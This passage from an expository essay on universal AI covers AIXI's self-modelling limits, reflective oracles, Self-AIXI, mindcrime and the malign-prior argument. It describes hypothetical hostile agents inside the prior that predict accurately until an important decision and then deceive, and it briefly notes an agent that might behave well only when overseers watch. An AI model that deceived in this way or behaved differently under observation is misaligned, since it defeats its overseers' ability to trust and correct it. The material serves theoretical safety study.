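Paul Christiano examines this difficulty in *AIXI and Existential Despair*. He imagines an agent that approximates AIXI on a physical computer inside an indestructible box. A wire W1 carries inputs into the box and a wire W2 carries outputs out of it. The universe has a short description that the agent can infer, and specifying the bits on the two wires takes another 10,000 bits. Christiano first pretends that the agent can perform Solomonoff induction perfectly, and considers two models that it might learn:

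- In Model 1, the agent's outputs determine the values on W2, physics governs everything else, and the inputs come from W1.
- In Model 2, physics governs everything, including the agent's computer and therefore W2. The inputs come from W1, and the program ignores the outputs that the agent sends it.

Both models predict the inputs perfectly, because the physical computer puts the agent's outputs on W2. But Model 1 needs extra instructions to find W2 and override physics there. Christiano estimates that this makes Model 2 about 10,000 bits shorter, which gives it $2^{10{,}000}$ times the weight.

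The models make different predictions about actions the agent doesn't take. Suppose the agent outputs a 1, and a 1 on W2 opens a door. Under Model 1, the door would have stayed shut if the agent had output a 0. Under Model 2, the door would have opened anyway, because the value on W2 follows from the physics of the computer. AIXI chooses by comparing the rewards that different actions would bring, so it can have a reason to prefer one action under Model 1 but not under Model 2.

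This complicates both the realist and the instrumentalist view of hypotheses. By a realist's standard, Model 2 is the better description, because physics does produce the agent's outputs, but Model 2 gives an agent that believes it no grounds for choosing any action. An instrumentalist can't say that only predictions of the actual inputs matter, because the two models predict the same actual inputs and still lead to different choices.

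If these were the only two models, the agent would still behave reasonably. Model 2 adds the same amount to the value of every action, so Model 1 would determine every choice despite its tiny weight. Christiano worries about models of intermediate length. In his Model 3, the agent's outputs also have no effect, except that one string of 19 bits brings a large reward. If this exception adds 100 bits to the model's length, Model 3 has $2^{9{,}900}$ times the weight of Model 1. The agent would output the string, receive no special reward, and move on to a Model 4 with a different string. Christiano calls the example intentionally silly, but he expects the real behaviour to be arbitrary in more complicated ways.

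Readers of the post objected, among other things, that the strange models should cancel out, because for every model that predicts a reward for some string, another predicts an equal loss. Christiano had considered it "outlandishly unlikely" that everything would add up to normal behaviour, and this seems right. If the model that predicts the reward is one bit shorter than the one that predicts the loss, it has twice the weight. Model 1 has only $2^{-9{,}900}$ of the strange models' weight, so the cancellation would have to be almost perfect for it to have any influence.

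A better objection is that AIXI's prior doesn't penalize an environment program for the information in the agent's actions, because the program receives them as input. Connecting the actions to W2 would still take extra bits, but Model 1 would benefit if the agent sometimes chose its actions with truly random bits. Model 2 would have to supply these bits itself, whereas Model 1 receives them. Each random bit that visibly affected the inputs would halve Model 2's weight relative to Model 1's, so 10,000 of them would cancel Model 2's advantage. Model 3 would lose weight in the same way. If the agent's computer is fully deterministic, Model 1 doesn't get this benefit.

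Christiano also considers a more realistic agent that can't do perfect induction. Because the agent is part of its universe, it can't simulate that universe completely, so it can check only a few of the values that Model 2 implies for W2. But it can confirm on almost every step that W2 matches its own output, as Model 1 predicts. If it treats each unchecked value as a coin flip, Model 2 loses half its weight for each one, and Model 1 may end up with more weight.

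Christiano doesn't think we can rely on this. A sensible method of inference would give some fixed probability to Model 2 being exactly right, instead of halving that probability for each value the agent had no time to check. The agent may also be able to observe its own hardware, and once it can see what causes the values on W2, it gains little by treating W2 as a special case. Finally, its inference software might use the fact that an algorithm produces the agent's outputs. The agent would behave well only as long as it failed to realise something about itself, which Christiano considers a very fragile basis for good behaviour.

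### Deriving the world from the inputs

Müller's own theory, in *Law without law* (2019), starts from the state of an observer at one moment and does not assume an external world. This state is a finite string of bits that describes everything in the observer's memory and current observations, conscious or not. Müller postulates that Solomonoff induction determines the chances of what the observer will see next. A state x grows into x0 or x1, with probabilities proportional to M(x0) and M(x1).

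In the usual theory, these probabilities are a predictor's guesses about some unknown process, but in Müller's theory they are objective chances with no process behind them. The observer doesn't need to know them or be able to reason. Müller's examples include an insect about to crawl off a table, and he also applies the rule to a digital description of the whole Earth.

The main theorem applies to any computable probability distribution μ over sequences of bits, such as the one we get from a universe and a pointer. With probability at least $2^{-K(\mu)}$, the observer's chances approach those given by μ as the state grows. If a universe and its pointer took ten bits to describe, this would happen with a probability of at least 1 in 1,024. From then on, it would look to the observer as if that universe were producing the inputs. Shorter descriptions have a higher guaranteed minimum probability,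 so Müller concludes that observers should expect to find themselves in a world with simple laws.

The proof uses the ordinary convergence theorem, by which the predictions of M would approach those of μ with probability 1 if μ were generating the bits. M also assigns any set of sequences at least $2^{-K(\mu)}$ times the probability that μ assigns it. The set of sequences on which M's predictions approach those of μ has probability 1 under μ, so it has probability at least $2^{-K(\mu)}$ under M.

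The theorem is less surprising if we think of M as a mixture. Drawing data from a mixture is equivalent to drawing one component at random according to the weights, then drawing the data from that component. The component drawn is μ with probability equal to μ's weight, and the predictions then converge to μ's. A realist might therefore object that Müller's law amounts to choosing a world by lottery. But as we saw, the same M can be written as many different mixtures, so there is no unique list of worlds for the lottery to draw from. This fits Müller's view that the computations playing the role of worlds are "extremely convenient (and hence meaningful) fictions" that no actual machine carries out.

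Müller acknowledges several limits of the theory. He doesn't know whether the chances approach some computable distribution with a total probability of 1. The convergence holds only in the long run, and the theory's predictions are limited to those that don't depend on the reference machine. In the current version, a state can only get longer, so observers never forget anything. Müller considers this unrealistic and is working on a version without this restriction.

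Müller also has to explain why different observers seem to share a world. Suppose a friend's brain contains a growing string of bits. We can calculate the chances for that string from the world we infer, or from Müller's law, which uses only the string itself. He proves that the two sets of chances converge as the friend takes in more bits, and argues that they already agree closely for ordinary people, whose states contain enough information to infer the same world. In unusual cases they can differ. In his example, someone running a simulated world suddenly places a giant pink rabbit in a spacesuit next to the house of an inhabitant named Charlie. The Charlie on the screen sees the rabbit. But under Müller's law, Charlie's own future depends only on her state, and nothing in it suggested a rabbit, so she will most likely continue to experience a world without one. Müller calls the figure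 on the screen a probabilistic changeling and admits that the result is extremely counterintuitive.

The philosopher Kelvin McQueen, a realist, debates the theory with Müller in *Realism about the external world* (McQueen and Müller, 2026). They discuss one of the theory's main applications, the problem of Boltzmann brains, which form by chance, complete with false memories, in a universe that lasts long enough. If they greatly outnumber ordinary brains, it might seem that each of us is probably one of them. Müller answers that the number of copies is irrelevant. A Boltzmann brain's future is a burst of random radiation, which its memories do not help to compress, so induction gives that future a low probability. McQueen objects that a person's state also includes information the person is unaware of, which could contain traces of the chaotic surroundings. Müller replies that almost all such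 brains would be nearly uncorrelated with their surroundings. Both accept that the theory still has to explain what people should expect when they know only part of their own state.

McQueen also objects that it is unclear what the chances are chances of. If a self moves from one state to the next, the theory needs something like a soul, and the states that no soul enters would be empty. If selves are only patterns among the states, something has to connect the states that belong to the same self. In an ordinary physical world, continuity in space and time can connect them, but strings of bits without a world have no such continuity. Müller takes "What will happen to me next?" as a basic question that needs no definition of "me", and compares the situation to quantum theory, which predicts successfully although physicists disagree about what its probabilities mean. He and McQueen agree that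 this answer is not yet enough. Physicists can check quantum probabilities by repeating an experiment and comparing results, but in general nobody can do this for the private chances in Müller's theory.

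## Can AIXI contain a model of itself?

AIXI's environments can contain other agents. A chess program is computable, so a world in which AIXI plays against it is also computable and has some weight in the mixture. The same is true of every other computable agent, including computable imitations of AIXI. But no environment in the mixture contains AIXI itself, because no computer can calculate AIXI's policy or even approximate it from below.

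The universal mixture contains itself but not AIXI, because the mixture only adds probabilities, whereas AIXI also has to choose an action. Suppose a computer approximates the values of Left and Right from below. At successive stages it has 0.30 and 0.20, then 0.30 and 0.35, then 0.40 and 0.35. The larger of the two numbers never falls, so the computer is also approximating the best value from below. But the better action has changed twice. To approximate the policy from below, the computer would have to raise the probability of one action above 1/2 and never lower it again, even though the other action might still overtake it. Leike and Hutter's proof that AIXI is uncomputable rules out another method of approximating the policy from below.

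AIXI therefore lacks a grain of truth when it interacts with another AIXI, because its hypotheses don't include the process that generates its inputs. Its predictions might still be good, but the convergence theorem no longer guarantees this.

Adding the missing policy to the hypotheses doesn't help. Suppose two agents play matching pennies. Each shows heads or tails, and the first agent wins if the coins match, while the second wins if they differ. The first agent expects heads, so it shows heads. If we give the second agent this policy as its main hypothesis, it shows tails. If we then correct the first agent's hypotheses, it switches to tails, so the second agent's hypotheses are wrong again. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Alexander Meulemans and colleagues describe this circle as the core of the grain-of-truth problem. Solving it requires a class of hypotheses that already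 contains the agents that choose best according to that class.

### The anvil and the memory chip

Bensinger thinks AIXI's difficulty in modeling itself has a more fundamental cause than uncomputability. AIXI's hypotheses describe how its inputs depend on its actions, and none of them identifies the agent's calculations with a physical process. In his best-known example, a robot running AIXI drops an anvil on its head to see what happens. The robot can consider inputs that might follow, but not its own death.

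One could add halting programs to the hypotheses. Bensinger objects that a program that prints all the inputs so far and then halts is longer than one that continues, and that nothing in the robot's experience is evidence against the shorter one.

This objection is too strong. Even the standard mixture gives some probability to the inputs ending, because some programs stop printing. A program also doesn't always need separate instructions for the end of the inputs. Suppose a program simulates a universe and points to a camera in it. When the simulated anvil crushes the camera, the program prints whatever is then at the location it points to.

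An AIXI specialist, commenting anonymously on Bensinger's argument, saw no real difference between receiving no more inputs and receiving a blank observation with a fixed, low reward for ever. The second possibility is an ordinary computable environment. AIXI might drop the anvil before learning that this is dangerous, but so might any learner, and its designers could use punishments to teach it. Bensinger doubts that the lesson would generalise correctly. If people deliver the punishments by pressing a button, the agent may learn to avoid cliffs only when those people are watching.

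He also imagines a scanner that reads the agent's transistors and adds the results to the agent's inputs. The agent could learn to predict the scans and notice that they correlate with its own actions. It still wouldn't expect a change in the transistors to change how it chooses, because its action formula takes a maximum over every future action.

Nate Soares, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the same point using the example of a cosmic ray. He thought that even an agent that had noticed the connection would give up no reward to keep the ray out of its memory. Suppose the agent has ten presses left, and Left always gives a reward of 1 while Right gives 0. A ray is about to damage the chip so that the agent will press Right every time. Putting up a shield would use up one press, so the agent would get a total reward of 9 with the shield and 0 without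 it. If AIXI has an accurate model of the buttons and nothing else, it expects 10 without the shield, because it assumes it will keep choosing Left.

The specialist's answer to cases like this was that an environment that starts treating one action as another after cycle 718 is still computable, so AIXI already has it among its hypotheses. AIXI can therefore consider that, after the ray, the robot may press Right whatever AIXI outputs. Under this hypothesis, it expects 0 without the shield and 9 with it, so it buys the shield. The decision is right, but AIXI's reason for it is slightly wrong, since it expects to go on choosing Left while its arm does something else.

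The specialist granted that AIXI can't fully understand its own workings, but doubted that humans or any other agents can. So the specialist and Bensinger agree that AIXI can't describe itself exactly, but disagree about whether an approximate description would be good enough. The theorem that AIXI is absent from its own hypotheses settles only the question of exact self-description. Whether an approximate description is good enough depends on how much weight the agent gives to the right kind of damage before it has experienced any, and neither of them could prove what that weight would be.

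### What an embodied AIXI could learn

Soares also designed games that a physical AIXItl, the computable agent that searches for policies with provable claims, must lose. In one, a robot called Rob carries cargo worth $1 and meets a robot called Omega, whose cargo is worth $100. Omega will trade only if the first eight registers of Rob's memory contain a simple program that is certain to drop Rob's cargo. If Rob runs AIXItl, it controls only its output register. It can't write the required program into the others, so it never gets the trade, however often the game is repeated.

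In another game, Rob can cheat Omega only after a large computation, which produces heat that Omega can detect. Omega defects whenever Rob heats up. Both get 2 if they cooperate, and both get 1 if Omega defects. AIXItl runs an enormous number of programs in every cycle, so it always heats up and gets 1.

These games show that AIXItl isn't the best possible agent once it has a body, but they don't show that it lacks a model of itself. An agent with perfect self-knowledge would also lose the first game if it could write to only one register, and Soares gave a small fixed program that wins without any knowledge of itself. So some commenters blamed the way he had connected AIXItl to the robot. Soares replied that if AIXItl's outputs could rewrite its program, it might no longer be AIXItl after the first step, and the theorems that guarantee its performance would no longer apply. This is true,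 but it doesn't show that AIXItl lacks a model of itself.

In a longer exchange about self-knowledge in the comments, one commenter argued that an embodied AIXI could learn that it has a body, for instance by seeing itself in a mirror. Its hypotheses include simulations of the whole room, with a computable imitation of AIXI in place of the chip. Another commenter replied that AIXI has a fixed account of how it chooses its actions, and that its hypotheses differ only about the environment.

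The first commenter then found the boundary within the simulation. The program receives an action, sets the voltage on the simulated robot's output wire to match, and simulates the physics from there to the robot's input wire. It doesn't use the simulated chip to compute the next output from that input, because the next action comes from outside the program. The commenter conceded the argument at this point, but later doubted whether AIXI's definition requires programs to work this way.

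Christiano's Model 2 suggests that the doubts were reasonable. It computes the state of the output wire from physics and does not use the agent's actions. AIXI's hypotheses include such programs if they replace the chip with something computable, but these programs give the agent no grounds for choosing an action.

Soares said he had never claimed that Solomonoff's updating rule couldn't learn these facts. He thought the problem was the prior, and he wanted to show that building ever better approximations of AIXI would not be enough to produce a good embodied agent.

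### Predicting actions and inputs together

The obvious fix is to have the agent predict its own actions the same way it predicts its inputs. Cole Wyeth and Marcus Hutter examined this idea in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* and noted that people had usually assumed, without proof, that it would fail.

Their agent, joint AIXI, uses a universal mixture ξ over complete histories, in which actions and inputs alternate. To predict the input e that will follow an action a after the history h, it conditions on the action as if it were another observation:

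$$\xi(e\mid h,a)=\frac{\xi(hae)}{\xi(ha)}$$

Joint AIXI then follows the policy that is optimal for these predictions.

Joint AIXI's own actions therefore affect its posterior weights. For example, suppose it can press Left or Right and considers two worlds equally likely. In world A, agents press Left three quarters of the time and every press gives a reward of 1. In world B, they press Left a quarter of the time and no press gives a reward. The choice of button doesn't affect the reward in either world, so AIXI would expect 1/2 from each button. But for joint AIXI, by Bayes' rule, pressing Left raises the weight of world A to 3/4 and pressing Right lowers it to 1/4. It therefore expects 3/4 from Left and 1/4 from Right, and prefers Left because pressing it is evidence of being in world A. Philosophers call this way of choosing evidential decision theory. Under causal decision theory, an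 agent would instead consider only what its action causes.

Joint AIXI has the same problem as AIXI, now with its own actions. Its policy is harder to compute than any component of its mixture, so the process that generates the history isn't among its hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter therefore consider the worst case, in which an adversary chooses the actions.

They use a very simple environment, in which the reward always equals the action, 0 or 1. An earlier theorem by Tor Lattimore and colleagues, about sequences in which every second bit copies the one before it, implies that joint AIXI never fully learns this rule for some series of actions. Its probability for the correct reward falls short of 1 by at least some fixed amount infinitely often. If that amount is 0.1, for example, the probability is at most 0.9 infinitely often, so the product of all the probabilities goes to 0. This can't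 happen with AIXI's mixture, because the product of its probabilities for the correct rewards never falls below the weight it gives the copying environment.

The failure disappears if we rescale joint AIXI's probabilities at every step so that they add up to 1. Its predictions then converge to the correct inputs in any deterministic environment in the class, whatever the actions, as long as the inputs never stop. In the copying example, the wrong reward therefore gets almost no probability after rescaling. This means that without rescaling, joint AIXI keeps assigning the missing probability to the history ending, with no more rewards, rather than to the wrong reward.

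The series of actions that causes the failure is uncomputable, and Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose it. They also leave open whether rescaling helps when the environment involves chance, and they haven't proved that joint AIXI learns quickly from the actions it would actually take. The result therefore limits what one can guarantee about joint AIXI, but doesn't show that the agent would behave badly.

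### An oracle for questions about its own users

AIXI is harder to compute than its hypotheses, and giving it more powerful hypotheses doesn't obviously change this. If the environments could consult a halting oracle, the best agent for that larger class of environments might need a stronger oracle, one that answers questions about machines that use the first. Giving the environments this stronger oracle could create the same problem again, and so could every later step.

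A reflective oracle breaks this sequence by answering questions about machines that consult the same oracle. Each question is whether a given machine T, run on a given input x with access to the oracle, outputs 1 with probability greater than a given number p.

The oracle avoids contradiction by answering at random when the probability exactly equals the threshold in the question. Consider a machine that asks the oracle whether it will itself output 1 with probability above 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Any fixed answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the machine outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, so the rule allows a random answer.

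If a machine may run forever without an output, the oracle can also assign the missing probability to 0 or to 1, so it does not have to solve the halting problem.

Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proved in 2015 that reflective oracles exist. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein showed in 2016 that some of them are limit computable.

To build an agent, we let the environments be machines with access to the oracle and form a universal mixture over them. The agent then has to find out which action has the higher value. If all values lie between 0 and 1, it can describe a machine that first flips a fair coin. On heads, the machine outputs 1 with a probability equal to the value of Left. On tails, it outputs 1 with a probability of one minus the value of Right. The total probability of a 1 is

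$$\tfrac12 V(\text{Left})+\tfrac12\big(1-V(\text{Right})\big)$$

which is greater than 1/2 exactly when Left is better. With values of 0.8 and 0.5, for instance, it is 0.65. The agent asks the oracle whether this probability is above 1/2 and presses Left if the answer is yes. If the two values are equal, the answer may be random, but then either action is optimal.

A machine with access to the oracle can make this choice, so the agent is the same kind of machine as its environments, and its hypotheses include worlds that contain the agent. In matching pennies, the oracle's predictions are consistent only if each player shows heads with probability 1/2. If the oracle gave a probability of 0.6 for one player, the other player's best response would be to choose one side with certainty. The first player would then also choose one side with certainty, so the 0.6 would be wrong.

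Wyeth and Hutter think reflective AIXI neatly solves the problems they found with joint AIXI. Because some reflective oracles are limit computable, a program can also approximate reflective AIXI, with answers that improve the longer the program runs. Their main reservation is that reflective AIXI still has unlimited computing power, so it isn't clear what the theory implies about agents that improve themselves.

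Reflective AIXI's hypotheses can include perfect copies of it, but the agent is still outside each environment and supplies actions to it. The oracle gives the agent an exact description of agents like itself, but not the belief that it is one of them.

### Agents that predict themselves

Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023), propose an agent called Self-AIXI that has a second mixture, ζ, whose components are policies. Bayes' rule updates ζ on the agent's own actions, just as it updates the mixture of environments, ξ, on the inputs. Self-AIXI then chooses

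$$a=\arg\max_a Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a)$$

where Q is the reward it expects in ξ if it takes action a now and ζ chooses all its later actions. AIXI assumes that its later actions will be the best ones, whereas Self-AIXI relies on a forecast of what they will be.

For example, suppose ζ contains two policies with equal weight, one that presses Left with probability 3/4 and another that presses it with probability 1/4. At first, the agent assigns probability 1/2 to pressing Left. After it presses Left once, the first policy's weight rises to 3/4, and the predicted probability of another Left rises to 5/8.

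If Left always gives a reward of 1 and Right gives 0, Self-AIXI will press Left every time. Its forecast probability of pressing Left will approach 3/4 but never exceed it, because "always press Left" isn't one of the policies in ζ. It will therefore keep expecting a reward of about 3/4 from each later press and receiving 1. Adding the missing policy to ζ with any positive weight solves the problem here, because the forecast probability then approaches 1.

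Self-AIXI also generally needs a grain of truth about itself. Catt and colleagues prove that its expected performance approaches AIXI's, assuming that the class of policies it considers includes its own. Later work has shown that reflective oracles can provide such a class. The proof also assumes that taking an arbitrary action it wouldn't normally take doesn't make the agent's forecasts of its own value much worse. Catt and colleagues conjectured that this holds apart from some exotic cases, but Meulemans and colleagues report that it fails for Solomonoff mixtures. So the theorem is correct, but it doesn't cover the universal agent that the name Self-AIXI suggests.

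Catt and colleagues also tested computable approximations of AIXI and Self-AIXI, using context tree weighting. The Self-AIXI approximation did better in three environments and equally well in two. This suggests that an agent can benefit from predicting its own choices even where the theorem gives no guarantee.

Self-AIXI's beliefs about itself are separate from its beliefs about the world. An action changes only the weights of the policies, and an input changes only the weights of the environments. Meulemans and colleagues remove this separation by using universes as hypotheses, each of which gives the probabilities of both the agent's actions and its inputs. A mixture ρ of universes gives a "self-model", ρ(a | h), and an "environment model", ρ(e | h, a). Actions and inputs both change the weights of the universes, so the agent's actions can be evidence about the world, as they were for joint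 AIXI.

Their main application is the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of oneself. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator 0. The agent gives a weight of 0.8 to universes in which the other player is its copy and always makes the same move, and 0.2 to universes in which the other player tosses a coin. Before choosing, it considers itself equally likely to cooperate or defect in either kind of universe. If it cooperates, the other player cooperates with probability 0.9, so it expects 2.7. If it defects, that probability is 0.1, so it expects 1.4. An agent that regarded the other player's move as independent of its own would defect, because defecting yields more whichever move the other player makes.

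AIXI could also start cooperating after many rounds, since its hypothesis class includes an environment in which the other player's move always equals its own. But in that environment, AIXI's move is an input that determines the other player's. In a universe hypothesis, the two moves can instead match because the same program produces both. Shared programs also make a universe shorter to describe, so a prior that favours short descriptions gives extra weight to universes in which agents resemble each other.

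An agent that predicts a universe containing itself again needs a grain of truth. The universe depends on the agent's prior, because changing the prior can change the agent's actions. Meulemans and colleagues extend reflective oracles to this case and construct an alternative, the reflective universal inductor. Its oracle answers questions about the predictions of a mixture over machines that may consult that same oracle. Unlike a reflective oracle, it doesn't reassign the probability that a machine never finishes to an output of 0 or 1. But all agents that use it must share one prior, and they can consult it only a limited number of times per output, so they can't plan over an infinite future.

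### Is a forecast of one's own actions a self-model?

An agent's forecast of its own actions can be very shallow. For example, an agent that can press Left or Right could use Laplace's rule of succession to predict its next press from two counters, one for each option. The counters contain nothing about what the agent wants or how it chooses, and they would work equally well for predicting another agent's presses.

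Self-AIXI's forecast can be much richer. Catt and colleagues point out that if ζ includes all computable policies, it can represent the process of evaluating actions and choosing a better one. It also gives probabilities for what the agent would do after histories that never happen. That is a reasonable standard for a self-model, since a world model similarly predicts the effects of actions not taken, and ζ meets it for behaviour. But ζ needn't identify the mechanism behind the behaviour, because the agent's actions can't distinguish between two policies that always choose alike, even if one describes the agent's circuits correctly and the other describes a different machine.

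An agent can have a self-model without using it to plan. The first agent that Meulemans and colleagues define ignores ρ(a | h), the forecast of its own actions, when it plans, because it assumes, like AIXI, that its future actions will be the best ones. They note that an ordinary agent with ρ(e | h, a) as its only environment would behave identically, although it would have no beliefs about itself. We therefore can't tell from the first agent's behaviour whether it has a self-model.

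Another of their agents plans only one step ahead and uses the self-model to predict its later actions, as Self-AIXI does. Suppose that, in the cosmic ray example, a visible flash has accompanied such rays before, and that after each flash the agent pressed Right for a while and then recovered. Self-AIXI can learn this pattern from its own actions. When it considers going without the shield, it can expect its own choices to get worse after the next flash, because it will press Right again. It then counts the lost reward and buys the shield. AIXI can reach the same decision only through the hypothesis that its choices will stop affecting the world.

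This still falls short of a model of the agent's physical basis. Self-AIXI's forecast links a flash to bad choices, but it need not represent a chip. A universe hypothesis can include the chip, the ray and the resulting actions in one description, which Bensinger found missing in AIXI. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring went further in 2012 and defined an agent as just a set of bits on the tape of the machine that computes its world. Wyeth and Hutter agree that this seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but doubt that a theory with so few assumptions can be useful.

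## Do hypotheses that describe minds put minds inside the agent?

A universe hypothesis that includes the agent's chip can also include the people who made the chip. If a computer could simulate a person, some computable environments contain people. AIXI's mixture gives every computable environment a positive weight, so AIXI may seem to contain every mind that a computer could simulate.

A 2010 essay on the forum LessWrong similarly argued that running AIXI's method of prediction on an infinite computer would actually create all the universes the method considers. It also argued that simulation is the core of intelligence, so any sufficiently powerful agent will run many simulated universes with conscious inhabitants, and we probably live in one of them.

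The essay claims only that running the method would create universes, but even that is too strong. The author acknowledged that AIXI is uncomputable and relied instead on the time-limited version, AIXItl, which runs candidate policies rather than environments. The argument better fits a device that approximates the Solomonoff prior by running all programs in parallel, because some of those programs simulate universes, though even this device would never have run every program.

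### Description, weight, simulation and influence

The argument from "all computable environments" to "all computable minds" combines four claims:

- A component of the mixture describes a mind.
- That component has a noticeable posterior weight.
- A realisation of the agent simulates the mind.
- The mind affects the agent's predictions.

None of the first three implies the next one on the list.

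A component can describe a mind and have almost no weight. Suppose two programs fit the agent's inputs equally well, and the one that simulates people is ten bits longer. The simulating program has $2^{-10}$, or 1/1,024, of the other program's weight. If no other programs fit, its posterior weight is 1/1,025. If it had printed a wrong bit at the start, its weight would be zero, but it would still describe the same people.

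Programs with people in them can still have substantial weight. If each were ten bits longer than the rival, 1,024 of them would together have as much weight as the rival. If the agent is a robot in a city, people cause many of its inputs, and the shortest program that fits those inputs may be a simulated universe that includes the people, with a pointer to the robot's camera.

A component can also have a noticeable weight even if nothing simulates the minds it describes. For example, a program might simulate an inhabited planet and, after each simulated day, print the last binary digit of twice the population. Twice a whole number is always even, so the program prints only 0s. If the agent's inputs so far are all 0s and the reference machine has a short codeword for this program, the program has a noticeable weight. Once a device that computes the mixture determines that the program prints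 only 0s, it can include this weight without simulating the inhabitants.

A less clever device might run the program anyway. It would then simulate the inhabitants, but they would not influence its predictions, because nothing they did could change the program's output.

Influence doesn't require simulation either. Suppose a different program prints 1 whenever its inhabitants light a certain beacon. The value of M(x1) then depends on what they do, just as the thousandth digit of π depends on the digits involved in calculating it. This is true of the exact prior, which nothing runs. The literature contains separate worries about simulated minds and influential minds, and either worry can apply without the other.

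### Could a model of a person be a person?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested the term "mindcrime" for cases in which the internal workings of an AI system do moral harm, for instance because they include conscious beings who suffer. The website Arbital lists four ways this might happen. A system might model people in great detail, imagine alien civilisations, have conscious components, or consider conscious versions of itself.

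Arbital gives Solomonoff induction as an "unrealistic example" of the danger in modelling people. An inductor that predicts by running many simulations of its surroundings and comparing them with its inputs may run many simulated people if its surroundings include people. There can be more simulated people than real ones, because the inductor may consider many possibilities for each person. Even a mundane problem can call for models of people, since reading the instructions on a toaster oven involves working out what their author meant.

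The worry applies to any model that is itself a person, even if it is not an exact copy of the person it models. A more efficient system might work with probabilities for a range of possible people instead of simulating any particular individual. Arbital replies that this calculation could still resemble a person closely enough to be conscious.

The worry applies only if running the right computation is enough for experience, whatever hardware runs it. People who think consciousness depends on the biology of brains reject this. The model also has to preserve whatever features of a person matter, and nobody knows which ones those are. A model might predict a person's next word from statistics about past conversations or by simulating every neuron. Müller's theory complicates this further by allowing a simulated person's experiences to differ from what the simulation shows.

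Finally, something has to run the model, and nothing runs exact AIXI. Even if a computation could have experiences just by existing as a mathematical object, the people described by AIXI's programs would exist whether or not anyone defined AIXI, so the agent wouldn't be responsible for them.

The number of people a realisation simulates can depend on how it handles equivalent programs. Every program has longer equivalents, so a device that runs every program separately would simulate a universe's inhabitants once for each version of that universe's program. A device that recognises the versions as equivalent could simulate the universe once, add up the versions' weights and make the same predictions. The agent that Veness and colleagues built simulates no people when it plans its moves in Pacman, because it draws its imagined futures from stored counts.

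Yudkowsky has proposed looking for a "nonperson predicate", a test that sorts programs into "definitely not a person" and "don't know". A test that always answers "don't know" never makes a mistake, but a useful one has to clear some programs that are complicated enough to predict people well. It also can't clear a whole class of programs if some program in the class can carry out any computation. Even a simulation of gravity might be dangerous in principle, because a large enough system of moving bodies could encode a computer that simulates a person. AIXI's hypotheses are such a class, so they would need checking one at a time. A reader of the Arbital page pointed out that the test might itself simulate a person while checking a program.

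### The argument that the Solomonoff prior is malign

The other worry is that simulated minds might influence the agent. Michael Cohen offered rewards for objections to an agent he had proposed in *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*. He paid $20 for the objection that it might simulate suffering agents and $120 for the objection that simulated aliens who predict accurately might have a short description.

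Christiano had made an argument about such aliens in 2016. He argued that the universal prior may be "malign", meaning that agents described by some of its programs could deliberately distort its predictions. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) develops the argument, which has roughly these premises:

1. Some very short programs simulate universes in which agents with preferences evolve and gain control of their surroundings.
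2. Some of these agents discover that their universe has a short program, and realise that their actions therefore contribute to the Solomonoff prior.
3. Some of them want to influence other universes in which people use this prior to make important decisions.
4. They can work out which parts of their universe a short program would be likely to read as its output, and they can control some of those parts.
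5. They use this control to output accurate predictions of another universe's data until an important decision comes up. They then output whatever will lead to the decision they want.
6. Their program is short enough, compared with other programs that fit the same data, to have a substantial share of the posterior weight.

Xu gives an example of how agents could control an output. Some program simulates our universe and, starting in the year 2100, prints a 1 every hour if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and a 0 if there isn't. We could make this program print any message by moving iron. The program is too complicated to have much weight, but the agents would look for simpler outputs.

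A program can predict well and later produce deceptive predictions without containing an instruction to deceive. The short program describes only the laws of a universe, its starting conditions and a rule for reading its output. The deception comes from what the universe's inhabitants decide to do, so the program need not be longer than one that only predicts well.

Simulating another universe can be the shortest way for a program to produce some data. Xu compares this to a programming language that ignores every letter not repeated ten times. The shortest way to write most programs in this language is to write one command that runs ordinary Python code, repeating each of its letters ten times, and then write the rest in Python. Nearly every short program would therefore bypass any safety features of the new language.

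Xu uses Conway's Game of Life to estimate the length of a program that contains agents. He estimates 6 bytes for the rules on a favourable reference machine, 8 bytes for a starting pattern and 2 bytes for reading a cell at regular intervals, a total of 16 bytes, or 128 bits. This total is very speculative. The figure for the starting pattern is a guess based on the smallest patterns known to grow for ever or copy themselves, and a pattern that does either is not necessarily intelligent. Xu gives a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes.

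### How the agents' program could compete

These lengths matter only relative to those of honest programs. In the earlier example with invented numbers, an honest program used 1,000 bits for our universe and 500 bits for a pointer to the robot's camera. The agents' program also has to specify their own universe, but its pointer might be shorter. An honest program has to pick out the camera from everything in our universe, including the insides of stars, whereas the agents would only imitate data that someone might use for an important decision.

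This narrowing is called the anthropic update. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a reference machine that favours the agents, and that one in a thousand decisions is important. By ignoring the other universes and decisions, the agents could concentrate their efforts by a factor of between a billion and a trillion, or about 30 to 40 bits.

If the agents choose at random which data to imitate, the hypothesis that describes them takes a one-bit penalty for every halving of the chance that they choose ours. The table compares the honest program with two versions of that hypothesis. Its numbers are invented, except for Xu's 128 bits.

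| Hypothesis | Agents' universe | Our universe | Locating our data | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest program | 0 | 1,000 | 500 | 1,500 |
| Agents with a large saving | 128 | 1,000 | 300 | 1,428 |
| Agents with a smaller saving | 128 | 1,000 | 400 | 1,528 |

The agents' hypothesis has $2^{72}$ times the weight of the honest one with the large saving, but only $2^{-28}$ times with the smaller saving. A difference of 100 bits in the saving therefore reverses the conclusion, and nobody knows how to measure the saving. This makes premise 6 the weakest part of the argument, but it also makes the possibility hard to rule out.

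The convergence theorem doesn't rule out a hostile hypothesis misleading AIXI on an important decision. If a deterministic program of 1,500 bits generates the inputs, the mixture's total log loss is at most 1,500 bits. Giving the correct outcome a probability of 1/1,024 adds 10 bits to the loss, so the theorem allows 150 such mistakes, and it doesn't prevent them from happening at the most important decisions. AIXI eliminates a deterministic program after one wrong prediction, but one may be enough if the decision is irreversible. A hostile hypothesis might even avoid the risk of elimination by predicting disaster after some action, as the dogmatic prior does, so that AIXI never takes the action and never tests the prediction.

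### Can the inhabitants find the output?

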